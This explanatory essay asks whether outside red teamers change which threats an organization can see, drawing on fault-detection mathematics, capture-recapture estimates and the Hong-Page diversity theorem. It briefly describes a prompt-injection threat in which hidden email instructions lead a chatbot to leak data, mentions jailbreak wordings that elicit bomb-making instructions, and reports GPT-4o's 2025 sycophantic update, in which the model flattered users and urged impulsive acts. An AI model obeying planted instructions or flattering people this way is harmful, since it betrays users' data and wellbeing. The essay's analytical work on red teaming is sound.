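# Whether Hiring Red Teamers From Outside Changes What Threats an Organization Can See

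## Threat models, red teams and the different kinds of outsider

A red team is a group that an organization assigns to attack or challenge one of its own systems or plans, so that it can learn of weaknesses before an enemy or an accident exposes them. Armies, software companies, banks and AI developers all use red teams. Some staff them with their own employees, while others hire outsiders, partly in the hope that outsiders will notice dangers that employees overlook.

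Definitions of "red team" differ in breadth. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, limits the term to groups authorized to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, also includes devil's advocates and independent advisers, and allows members from inside or outside the organization. The broader definition matters here because a devil's advocate can dispute the list of enemies, while a team that imitates a known enemy mostly tests the defenses.

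Red teaming comes from military war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security developed its own version in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one computer at once, which raised the risk that one user would read another's data. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe RAND's early attempts to break into such systems for the government, and a 1972 Air Force study reporting that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get around a system's security controls. The National Security Agency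 set up red teams to test classified systems in the 1980s. AI developers took up the term much later. Majumdar and colleagues recount that less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

### What a threat model contains, and what it leaves out

A threat model is an organization's working list of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to what. A company about to release a chatbot that can read email might list the risk that an attacker hides instructions in a message and the chatbot obeys them, leaking private company data. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives a similar example, along with one about a general chatbot that knows some law. The second example involves no attacker. A user with no legal training asks for advice, relies on the chatbot's false answer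 in court, and is fined. Security staff who think of threats as attackers could test a product for months without considering the risk of false legal advice.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, warns against focusing too much on particular adversaries, assets or techniques, and recommends a team with varied viewpoints. The practitioners base this recommendation on their experience and offer no measurements.

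An omission from the list does further damage because the list guides the testing. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it may give the team lockpicks and rope, but if it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it may give the team personnel files instead. Either way, the team tests the threat the bank has chosen, and if the vault stays shut, the bank may be reassured by a test of the wrong threat. A red team's brief, meaning the instructions, scope and rules it receives before it starts, tends to reproduce the gaps in the client's threat model. Hiring different people to carry out the same brief won't close those gaps unless they are free to depart from it.

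Coverage is the share of real threats that the threat model includes. If the chatbot faces twenty real threats and the company has listed twelve of them, coverage is 60 percent, whatever else is on the list. Marginal coverage is the number of threats that one more person or team adds to those already found. Nobody can measure coverage directly because nobody has the full list of real threats, so researchers count bugs, rule violations and harmful outputs instead.

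### Instances and kinds

Those counts mix up finding more instances of a known kind of threat with recognizing a kind the organization has not thought of. If a tester discovers a fortieth wording that gets the chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, coverage stays at twelve out of twenty, because the company already had bombs on its list. Coverage rises to thirteen if a tester points out a new kind of threat, such as people without lawyers taking the chatbot's legal advice to court.

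Individual instances are useful because engineers can fix each one, and a real attacker may need only one. But thousands of them can accumulate without adding a new kind of threat to the list. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers, and found that developers often gave testers a broad target, such as "harmful" behavior, hoping they would cover many risks. But in an exercise at Anthropic, some testers under time pressure kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. The size of the public set of attacks from that exercise, 38,961, doesn't show how many kinds of harm the testers thought to look for.

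The line between the two is not always sharp, because it depends on how finely the organization has divided its list. If the list has a single heading for "bad advice", false legal advice looks like another example of a known problem. In practice, the discovery counts as new for the purpose of coverage if the existing entry would not have led anyone to try legal questions or build a defense against them.

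The same distinction arises in military planning. The Defense Science Board describes standard intelligence assessments of foreign missiles as fairly limited extrapolations from what analysts had already observed. In 1998 a congressionally created commission, chaired by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, reviewed the same data, identified other paths adversaries might take to a missile, and reached different conclusions about the threat. The board considered this perhaps the most influential external red teaming the missile defense program had received. The commission widened the kinds of threat under consideration, but the board was judging its influence and did not check how many of the alternative paths any adversary later took.

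### How an organization loses a threat

A threat can be missing from a threat model because nobody notices it, because someone notices it but does not report it, or because someone reports it but the people who maintain the model never add it. An outsider's fresh perspective helps with noticing, but it helps much less when the organization's own staff have already seen the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a threat that the company knew about but missed just before a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in the model for some time, researchers were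 studying emotional reliance, and the company's written guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, yet no evaluation in the release process tracked it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch said that it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI weighed their unease against good scores and a trial in which a small number of users had liked the new version, and decided to launch.

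In this case, insiders sensed trouble. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's guidelines well, but their concerns were outweighed by the approval of members of the public, who were outsiders by almost any standard. Those members of the public were not a red team, and the trial collected ratings and preferences, which are poor at detecting flattery. This is also a single case, as described by the company itself. Still, the missing entry was a kind of threat, and the company left it out of the release process because it failed to act on what it already knew.

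A more familiar problem is that people keep their disagreements to themselves. The Defense Science Board observes that junior people are uneasy about disagreeing with senior ones in any group larger than two, and that an engineer will hesitate to challenge a chief engineer they must soon work for again. An outsider has less to fear from that chief engineer. But the board also warns that a red team can be captured by the bureaucracy, start guessing what the sponsor really wants, or be so far removed from decisions that nobody listens. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI companies. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of a conflict of interest, while an external team may recommend it but have no power to enforce it. All six exercises they examined found problematic behavior, but the developer did not decide against release in any of them.

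### Five respects in which someone can be outside

An outsider is someone outside the organization in at least one stated respect. Five respects matter for finding threats, and they can vary independently: who employs the person, who pays them, how well they know the system, what training and background they have, and what access they get.

A close precedent comes from a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* divides a reviewer's independence into three parts. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools, since a shared tool can hide the same error from both developers and reviewers. Managerial independence means they sit outside the development organizations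 and choose what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means the developers do not control the reviewers' budget. The US Navy achieved all three for its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and another check it. The checkers were therefore outsiders to the laboratory that wrote the software, but not to the Navy.

Missile defense gives clearer examples of red teamers who were outsiders in some respects but not others. In the 1990s the US program set up a red team, the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, out of concern that simple ways of defeating a missile shield were receiving too little attention. Its members were young military officers and government civilians with recent engineering degrees. Each mission had about half a dozen members, different people each time. They ultimately had the same employer and source of funding as the program they were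 trying to defeat. They were outsiders in the other three respects, because the organizers chose people without special expertise in countermeasures and gave them no classified information about the system. Using commercial software, standard machine tools and ordinary electronics, they designed countermeasures and often built them, and several of these worked in flight tests. A separate red team consisted entirely of British citizens, who studied the American system from foreign sources and unclassified American ones and had no direct contact with the people building it.

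The hands-on program seems to have been good at noticing threats, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether its findings had much effect on missile defense.

The people organizations usually mean by "outside help" differ just as much. The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind, though individual contracts vary.

| | Employer | Payer | Familiarity with the system | Training and background | Access |
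|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | A consulting firm | The client | Low at first, rising with each contract | Often much like that of the client's own specialists | Whatever the contract grants |
| Bug-bounty hunter | Self, or an unrelated employer | The organization, for each accepted report | Anything from none to years of private study | Mixed, often self-taught | Usually that of an ordinary user |
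| Recruited hacker | The organization, once hired | The organization | Low at first, then that of any employee | Unlike that of most colleagues | An employee's, after vetting |
| Auditor | An audit firm | Usually the organization under audit | Rises with every repeat audit | Schooled in the same standards as the staff under audit | Records and staff |
| Embedded evaluator | A third-party evaluator | Varies | Rises quickly | Often close to that of the developer's researchers | Some internal systems and staff |

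A bug-bounty hunter looks for flaws in an organization's software in return for rewards. A third-party evaluator is a separate organization that tests an AI developer's models or practices, and an embedded evaluator does that work from inside the developer. (The National Academies use "embedded" for nearly the opposite case, a review team that belongs to the development contractor and reports to the same managers as the developers.) Some governments have made a special effort to hire hackers, but a recruited hacker remains an outsider for long in only one of the five respects. After a year on the payroll, an unusual background may be all that still distinguishes the hacker from colleagues.

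"Hire from outside" can mean at least five different things. Someone who hopes for a fresh way of thinking wants a different background and perhaps low familiarity, while someone who worries that people will keep quiet about problems wants a different employer and a different payer. Showing a tester less also makes them more of an outsider, but they may then miss threats that only the internal details would reveal. The Navy's long-running search for weaknesses in its missile submarines treated access to those details as vital.

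### The comparison with one more insider

Almost any competent extra person will find something, so an outsider's finding threats is weak evidence for hiring outsiders. The same money could have bought more of an employee's time. The question is whether an outsider finds threats that an extra insider would miss at the same cost.

Evidence of that kind is scarce. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that independent reviewers had caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The claim is plausible, but it concerns errors in particular programs, and the committee's account of it includes no comparison with a larger in-house team. The committee saw drawbacks to both internal and outside review. Internal reviewers cost less and need less time to learn the system, but they share the developers' environment and corporate culture, which makes them prone to the same omissions. Outside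 reviewers avoid some of these omissions, but the further they are from daily development, the longer their findings take to reach anyone who can use them.

In an invented example, the chatbot company's list holds twelve of twenty real threats, and the company has a fixed sum to hire either another insider or an outsider. The insider would identify nine real threats, eight of them already on the list. The outsider would spend weeks learning the product and identify only five, three of them already on the list. The outsider therefore finds fewer threats but adds two to the list instead of one, provided that the outsider reports both and the company lists them. If four of the outsider's five had already been on the list, each hire would have added one threat, and if all five had been, the insider would have been the better hire.

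## How the blind spots of two searchers combine

The chatbot company's choice between an insider and an outsider depended on how much each one's findings overlapped with the existing list. Researchers have studied such overlap mathematically since the 1980s, first for computer programs that fail on the same inputs and later for people and methods that look for faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the mathematics for fault-finding in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They wrote about software, but the same algebra applies to threats.

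The model's miss probability, θA(i), is the chance that a searcher picked at random from those who use approach A fails to find fault i. If 27 people check a program's code and 21 of them overlook a certain fault, the estimate of θ for that fault is 21/27, or 78 percent. Another fault in the same program might have a θ of zero. The average of θA(i) over all the faults, written E[θA], is the share of faults that such a searcher misses on average.

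The model assumes that two searchers work separately, so whether one finds a given fault has no effect on whether the other finds it. The chance that both miss fault i is then the first searcher's chance of missing it multiplied by the second's.

### Two searchers with the same approach

If both searchers use approach A, the chance that both miss fault i is θA(i) squared. The share of all faults that both miss is the average of those squares, which the definition of variance splits into two parts:

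E[θA²] = E[θA]² + Var(θA)

If each searcher misses half the faults, most people would expect the two together to miss a quarter, which is E[θA]². But on average the pair misses E[θA]² + Var(θA), where the variance measures how much the difficulty differs from fault to fault. The variance cannot be negative, so the pair does worse than the simple calculation predicts unless every fault is equally hard to find.

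Suppose half the faults are easy, and a searcher has a 10 percent chance of missing each one, while the other half are hard, with a 90 percent chance. One searcher misses 50 percent of all faults on average. Two searchers both miss 1 percent of the easy faults and 81 percent of the hard ones, which is 41 percent overall, not the 25 percent found by multiplying their average miss rates. The second searcher helps less than that calculation predicts because most of the faults the first one missed are hard for both.

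"Same approach" here means another person of the same kind. One person searching twice would probably do even worse, because their habits would carry over to the second search.

### Two searchers with different approaches

Now let the second searcher use approach B, with miss probabilities θB(i). The share of faults that both miss becomes:

E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if the faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A shared blind spot is a threat that both searchers are likely to miss, and a few of those can make the covariance positive. When the covariance is negative, which a variance can never be, the pair misses fewer faults than the simple calculation predicts. In the example, suppose B misses 90 percent of the faults that A finds easy and 10 percent of those that A finds hard. B is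 no better than A on average, but A and B together miss only 9 percent of the faults, while two searchers like A or two like B would miss 41 percent.

That example is extreme, but a weaker version of the result holds much more generally. For every fault, (θA − θB)² is zero or more, because it is a square. Multiplying it out and averaging over the faults gives:

E[θA θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

The mixed pair therefore never misses more than the average of what two As and two Bs would miss. If two As miss exactly as much as two Bs, that average equals what either pair misses, so the mixed pair misses less than both whenever A and B have different miss probabilities for at least one fault. This holds even if the covariance of those probabilities is not negative.

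Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to larger teams. With five searches to divide among three equally good approaches, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They also show that the algebra still works when each fault is weighted by the failures it causes. This weighting matters for threats because a searcher who finds many small problems can easily miss the serious one. These results concern people who search separately and pool their findings, whereas the better-known Hong-Page theorem about diverse groups concerns people who improve on one another's solutions.

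### When a weaker second searcher helps

The guarantee depends on two As being as good as two Bs, which is rarely true in practice. If two As are better, the mixed pair will still beat two Bs, but it may do worse than two As.

When the first searcher is an A, a second searcher adds to the total only by finding faults that the first one missed. The better second searcher, whether another A or a B, is the one that would miss a smaller share of those faults. A B can therefore be the better choice even if it would miss every fault that the first A found.

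A weak searcher can fail this test even if its strengths are very different from the other searcher's. Suppose A misses 10 percent of one half of the faults and 30 percent of the other half, while B misses 90 percent and 60 percent of the same halves. The covariance is negative because B misses fewer faults in the half where A misses more. But A and B together miss 13.5 percent of the faults, while two As miss only 5 percent, because B misses more than A even in the half where A is weaker.

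Conversely, two individually inferior methods can make the best pair if they differ enough, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the older work on programs. Suppose method A misses 30 percent of every kind of fault, so that two searches using A together miss 9 percent. Method C misses 5 percent of one half of the faults and 75 percent of the other half, and method D does the reverse. C and D each miss 40 percent alone but less than 4 percent together.

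A manager can sometimes make up for a weaker method by giving it more time. An hour of one method may accomplish as much as three hours of another, so the methods should be compared at equal cost.

### The railway signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues tested the model on data from an experiment that psychologists had already run for another purpose. Fieldwork at railway signalling contractors had suggested that people who read code and people who test whether a program behaves correctly tend to find different faults. But the contractors' two groups also differed in expertise and in the difficulty of their work, and they did not search independently. The psychologists therefore recruited 88 computer science students, taught them all the principles of railway signalling, and trained half as code checkers and half as testers. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs.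 The psychologists had planted eight faults in each program, all of which they had seen in the field. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

The share of checkers who missed a fault gives an estimate of θA for that fault, and the share of testers who missed it gives θB. In Program 2, 15 percent of the checkers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers missed another. The table shows the percentage of faults that each combination of searchers would miss, according to the formulas.

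| | One checker | One tester | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if the covariance were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 41.2 | 47.2 | 23.5 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Program 2 | 44.0 | 49.3 | 25.3 | 32.9 | 17.9 | 21.7 |
| Both programs | 42.6 | 48.3 | 24.4 | 30.6 | 18.9 | 20.6 |

The mixed pair does better than independence would predict in Program 2, where the covariance is negative, and slightly worse in Program 1, where the covariance is slightly positive. Even in Program 1, the mixed pair beats a pair of checkers or a pair of testers. Testers were the weaker searchers in both programs, but they were the better choice to follow a checker because they were better at finding the faults that checkers missed. In Program 2, a second checker would miss 58 percent of the faults the first had missed, while a tester would miss 41 percent.

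Four of the sixteen faults involved a rule for turning a train's route into a computer-readable label. Checkers missed 70 percent of those and testers 29 percent, while on the other twelve, checkers missed 33 percent and testers 55 percent. Littlewood and colleagues used these averages for the two classes to predict results for a new program in which half the faults involve the labelling rule. They calculated that two testers would miss 19.2 percent of faults and one of each 19.4 percent, so the mixed pair would do slightly worse despite a negative covariance. But class averages leave out differences in difficulty within each class, which make two searchers of the same kind more likely to miss the same faults. Accounting for those differences with the figures for individual faults raises the two testers' miss rate to about 23 percent and leaves the mixed pair's almost unchanged, so the mixed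 pair does better. Sorting threats into broad categories can therefore make a second search of the same kind look more effective than it is.

These figures come from students, and the exclusions removed 17 of the 44 checkers but only 8 of the 44 testers, which could have changed how able the two groups appear. No pairs worked side by side; the results for pairs come from multiplying individual miss rates. Squaring a rate measured on a few dozen people also inflates the figures for repeated pairs, but by less than one percentage point, too little to change how the pairs rank.

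More seriously, the psychologists chose only faults that either method could in principle detect. This excluded faults that nobody would ever find, the kind of shared blind spot that should worry an organization most. The experiment measured how often people found faults from a full list the experimenters already had.

It also did not compare people with different employers or backgrounds. The checkers and testers were all computer science students and differed only in the method they had learned. If a short course of training produces that much difference, an organization may be able to get some of it by giving its existing staff different ways to search.

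### Programs that fail together

The idea of a varying miss probability came from engineers trying to build reliable systems. For critical jobs, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, they sometimes commission two or more programs from separate teams, hoping that one will work when another fails. If the failures were independent, two programs that each fail one time in a thousand would fail together one time in a million.

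In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining them still helped. According to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some single programs were more reliable than some groups.

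Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before. In their model, θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Some inputs are hard for almost any programmer to handle correctly, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even when written separately. The variance term then appears exactly as it does for searchers. The 2001 review gives a small invented example in which one program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.003 percent of inputs, but in the model they do so on 0.37 percent, about a hundred times as many. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller allowed the teams to use different methods, which replaced the variance with a covariance. This made it possible, in theory, for two programs to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

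In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of students. They collected 48 working programs written with tools and models from several companies, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the company or the language often made no difference. Among the pairs from different coding tools whose failures could be compared, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle passing through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the programs' shared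 specification. Red teams that work from the same brief can develop shared blind spots in the same way.

Humans and AI systems seem to differ more from each other than AI systems do among themselves, at least on some tasks. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared thousands of old human-written programs from a programming practice site with AI-written programs for the same three exercises. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases in one exercise, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5 percent of those by commercial AI models. In another exercise, the AI programs had high failure rates on almost every test case, while the human programs mostly passed. Pairs from the same source failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as is usual. Some pairs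 of one human and one AI program failed together less often than independence would predict, a negative covariance rarely seen in real programs. The exercises were simple, and Almeida and colleagues warn that their results for the most reliable programs rest on few remaining faults.

AI models that search programs for bugs miss things in a similar way, though searching a program is different from writing one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven AI models look for security bugs in twelve components of Windows. They examined 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown bug. In 77 of them, another model had already inspected the same function (a small section of the program) but never reported a bug there. Some of this was a difference in ability rather than in approach, since the best model found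 116 bugs and the worst found 4. The previously unknown bugs were also new instances of familiar kinds of fault, such as reading memory outside the permitted area.

Where an outside red teamer works is weak evidence about their blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI models. It cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, and recommends measuring how the models behave instead of counting providers.

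All these models assume that the teams work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, consider that unlikely, because developers often share an education and reference books, and a clarification sent to one team usually goes to all. Isolation is also not always best. Correcting an error in the specification removes a mistake that several teams might otherwise make, but it may also spread one person's view of the problem to all of them. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and systems engineers that catch errors in the requirements. Similarly, a thorough briefing from employees makes an outsider a more capable searcher but probably also makes them search more like the employees.

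### Estimating what both teams missed

The formulas need miss probabilities, which nobody knows outside an experiment. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of faults from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), researchers brought the method to software inspection in 1992.

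Suppose one team finds 40 threats, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all the threats, the first team has found two thirds of those as well, and since it found 40, there must be 60. In general:

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / shared finds

Here that is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two teams have found 50 different threats between them, so about 10 remain.

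A fair sample is a demanding assumption. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the formula by assuming that the two inspectors' finds are independent. It notes that the formula also treats every defect as equally easy to detect, though it allows the inspectors to differ in ability. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that when difficulty varies, even searchers who never communicate will tend to find and miss the same things.

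Suppose instead that there are 100 threats, 40 of which neither team can find. Of the other 60, the first team finds two thirds and the second finds half, independently. On average, the first team again finds 40 threats and the second finds 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is again 60. The 40 hidden threats don't affect the counts, so the teams believe they have missed 10 threats when they have missed 50.

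The error comes from the same covariance as before. Write sA and sB for the share of all threats that each team finds. The share that both find is on average sA × sB + Cov(θA, θB), so with large numbers of threats:

estimated total ≈ true total × (sA × sB) / (sA × sB + Cov(θA, θB))

If there are 100 threats, sA is 0.4, sB is 0.3 and the covariance is 0.08, the estimate is 100 × 0.12 / 0.20 = 60. The estimate is too low when the covariance is positive and too high when it is negative. Program 2 in the railway experiment had eight faults, and its average results would give an estimate of about 6.7 for two checkers and about 9.2 for a checker and a tester. Two similar teams will therefore tend to find many of the same threats and conclude that few remain.

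Refinements help with other problems but not much with this one. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives 59.5 in the example. A third list allows some checking. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that when cases of disease are counted from only two sources, there is no way to test whether the sources are independent. In French hospitals, the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same ones who report it to other registers, so the sources overlap more than independent ones would and the estimated number of cases is too low. But a third team that shares the blind spot of the first two won't reveal it either.

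The method has had mixed results in tests. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions using real inspection data and found that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that they substantially underestimated the number of defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favorable, but they asked the easier question of whether the estimate leads to the right decision about reinspecting a document. In their simulations of two inspectors, each with 30 defects, Chapman's version did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. The decision can be right even when the estimate is far off. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the estimate puts the total at 24, a company that requires 57 percent to be found will correctly pass the document. In the example with 100 threats, however, the teams have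 found 50 percent and believe they have found 83 percent, so the same company would stop searching too early.

Applying the formula to threats is also difficult because the teams have to agree on when two finds are the same. If each team finds dozens of wordings that make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, and only one exact wording appears on both lists, the formula will give an estimate of a thousand or more such wordings. If the teams count kinds of threat instead, all those wordings count as one threat, which both teams have found.

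Even a good estimate of how many threats remain undiscovered covers only those that similar searchers could eventually find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many useful changes to an AI model's instructions remain undiscovered. It treats the result as a minimum that covers only changes its own search process could produce. A similar estimate for two red teams would leave out any threat that nobody on either team would think to look for.

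## Whether diverse thinking beats individual ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, used a simulation and a theorem to argue that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals when people build on one another's answers instead of searching separately. According to Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, a university and a brief to the US Supreme Court have cited this argument for mixed teams in support of diversity policies, and philosophers have used it to defend democracy against rule by experts.

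Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean cognitive diversity, the differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers. They find it plausible that race, age or sex influences how people think, but their model doesn't depend on it. In their motivating example, an organization tests 1,000 job applicants, who all score between 60 and 90 percent, and can hire either twenty of the top scorers or twenty people at random.

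### A ring of random numbers

In the simulation, 2,000 positions form a ring, and each holds a random value between 0 and 100. The positions stand for possible solutions to a problem, such as designs for an engine, and the values stand for how good those solutions are. Each agent follows a rule of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the position one step ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. Its ability is its average final value over all 2,000 starting positions.

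Team members take turns. The first agent climbs until it is stuck, the next starts from there, and they continue until no member can improve on the position. Hong and Page compared teams of the individually best agents with teams picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials. In the table, diversity is the share of places in the rule where two team members differ, averaged over all pairs.

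| Team size and longest step | Score, best agents | Score, random agents | Diversity, best agents | Diversity, random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 12 steps | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, 12 steps | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, 20 steps | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The result is easy to reproduce. Grim and colleagues ran teams of nine on 1,000 different rings, and the random team won on 97.6 percent of them.

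The random teams win because the best agents are nearly identical. On one of the rings Grim and colleagues describe, all nine of the best agents used steps of 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the twelve step lengths. Nine random agents have about eleven of the twelve on average, so they have more steps to try when they get stuck.

Diverse groups in the model also give up very little individual ability. In one run that Hong and Page report in detail, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The gap between an experienced security tester and a novice is much larger.

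### What the theorem assumes

The theorem leaves out the ring and describes each agent only by the solution it stops at from each starting point. Hong and Page assume that agents never move to a worse solution, and that no agent finds the best solution from every starting point. They also assume that for every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool can improve on it, and that one agent has a higher average score than all the others. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that a team of N₁ agents picked at random outperforms a team of the best N₁ agents from another random group of N.

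*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets all these conditions, with four solutions and three agents. The table shows where each agent stops.

| Starting solution | Value | Agent 1 stops at | Agent 2 stops at | Agent 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

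Agent 1 is the best, averaging 12/16 against 11/16 for each of the others. Starting from a, Agent 1 reaches b and gets stuck, and a thousand copies of it would get stuck there too. But Agent 2 can go from b to c, and Agent 1 can then go from c to d, the best solution.

The proof makes the same comparison on a larger scale. A big enough random team will include someone who can improve on every imperfect solution, so it always reaches the best one. If m is the smallest chance of picking any particular agent, and |X| is the number of solutions, then for a random team of n agents:

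chance that the team can get stuck ≤ (|X| − 1) × (1 − m)ⁿ

This shrinks toward zero as n grows. For the other team, the proof allows the same agent to be picked repeatedly. If N is large enough, the best N₁ picks are all copies of the single best agent, which by assumption sometimes fails.

The proof can require very large teams. With 1,320 equally likely agents and 2,000 solutions, the formula guarantees less than a 5 percent chance of getting stuck only for teams of about 14,000. Smaller teams might do just as well, but this proof doesn't show that they do.

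The ring also does not meet one of the theorem's conditions. Steps go up to 12, so no agent can check more than twelve positions ahead, and about one position in thirteen has a higher value than all twelve positions after it. That makes roughly 150 of the 2,000 positions dead ends for every agent in the pool, so the theorem cannot explain why teams of ten did well in the simulation.

### The objections and the replies

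In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is trivial. She illustrates it with six agents, one for each face of a die. A team picked by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six agents. The best fifty picks from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the best agent. The first team wins because it has the best agent and five others, while the second has only the best agent. An employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, and if it could, they would divide up the work instead of all stopping at the same place.

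Romaniega takes this further by removing the copies and the random draws. The remaining result is that the best agent does better when joined by others who can improve on its failures, and the assumptions guarantee that the pool contains such agents. The same assumptions also imply that a large enough random team always finds the perfect solution and agrees on it unanimously, which few people would accept about a real committee.

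The result also depends on two easily overlooked assumptions, that no two solutions have exactly the same value and that no two agents tie for best. If two solutions have the same value, agents may pass the problem back and forth without improving it. Thompson gives an example in which three agents together do no better than the best one alone. If two agents tie for best, they may have complementary strengths, and Romaniega constructs a case in which the top two together always find the best solution, so no random team can beat them. Ties between agents matter more in practice because test scores are rarely precise enough to identify a single best applicant, and the people near the top may differ a great deal from one another. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, including no copies of agents, a rival theorem can be proved in which ability beats diversity.

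But Romaniega's small example supports Hong and Page better than Romaniega allows. Agents 2 and 3 together reach c from every starting point except d, where they stay, so their average is 13/16 against Agent 1's 12/16. Two weaker agents therefore beat the strongest one without copies or random draws, contrary to Romaniega's claim that no team without Agent 1 can outperform it.

Page had once written that the claim was "true, just as 1+1 = 2 is true". Page's reply to Thompson, titled "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", was more modest. It appears in full in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*. Page argued that exact ties have zero probability when values are random, and that the theorem's conditions are strict because they make the random team win every time, since the theorem was meant to show that this is possible at all. Page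 expected random teams to usually win in a much larger set of cases, and offered the simulation as evidence. Grim and colleagues cite a further reply by Daniel Kuehn, who concluded that most of Thompson's objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

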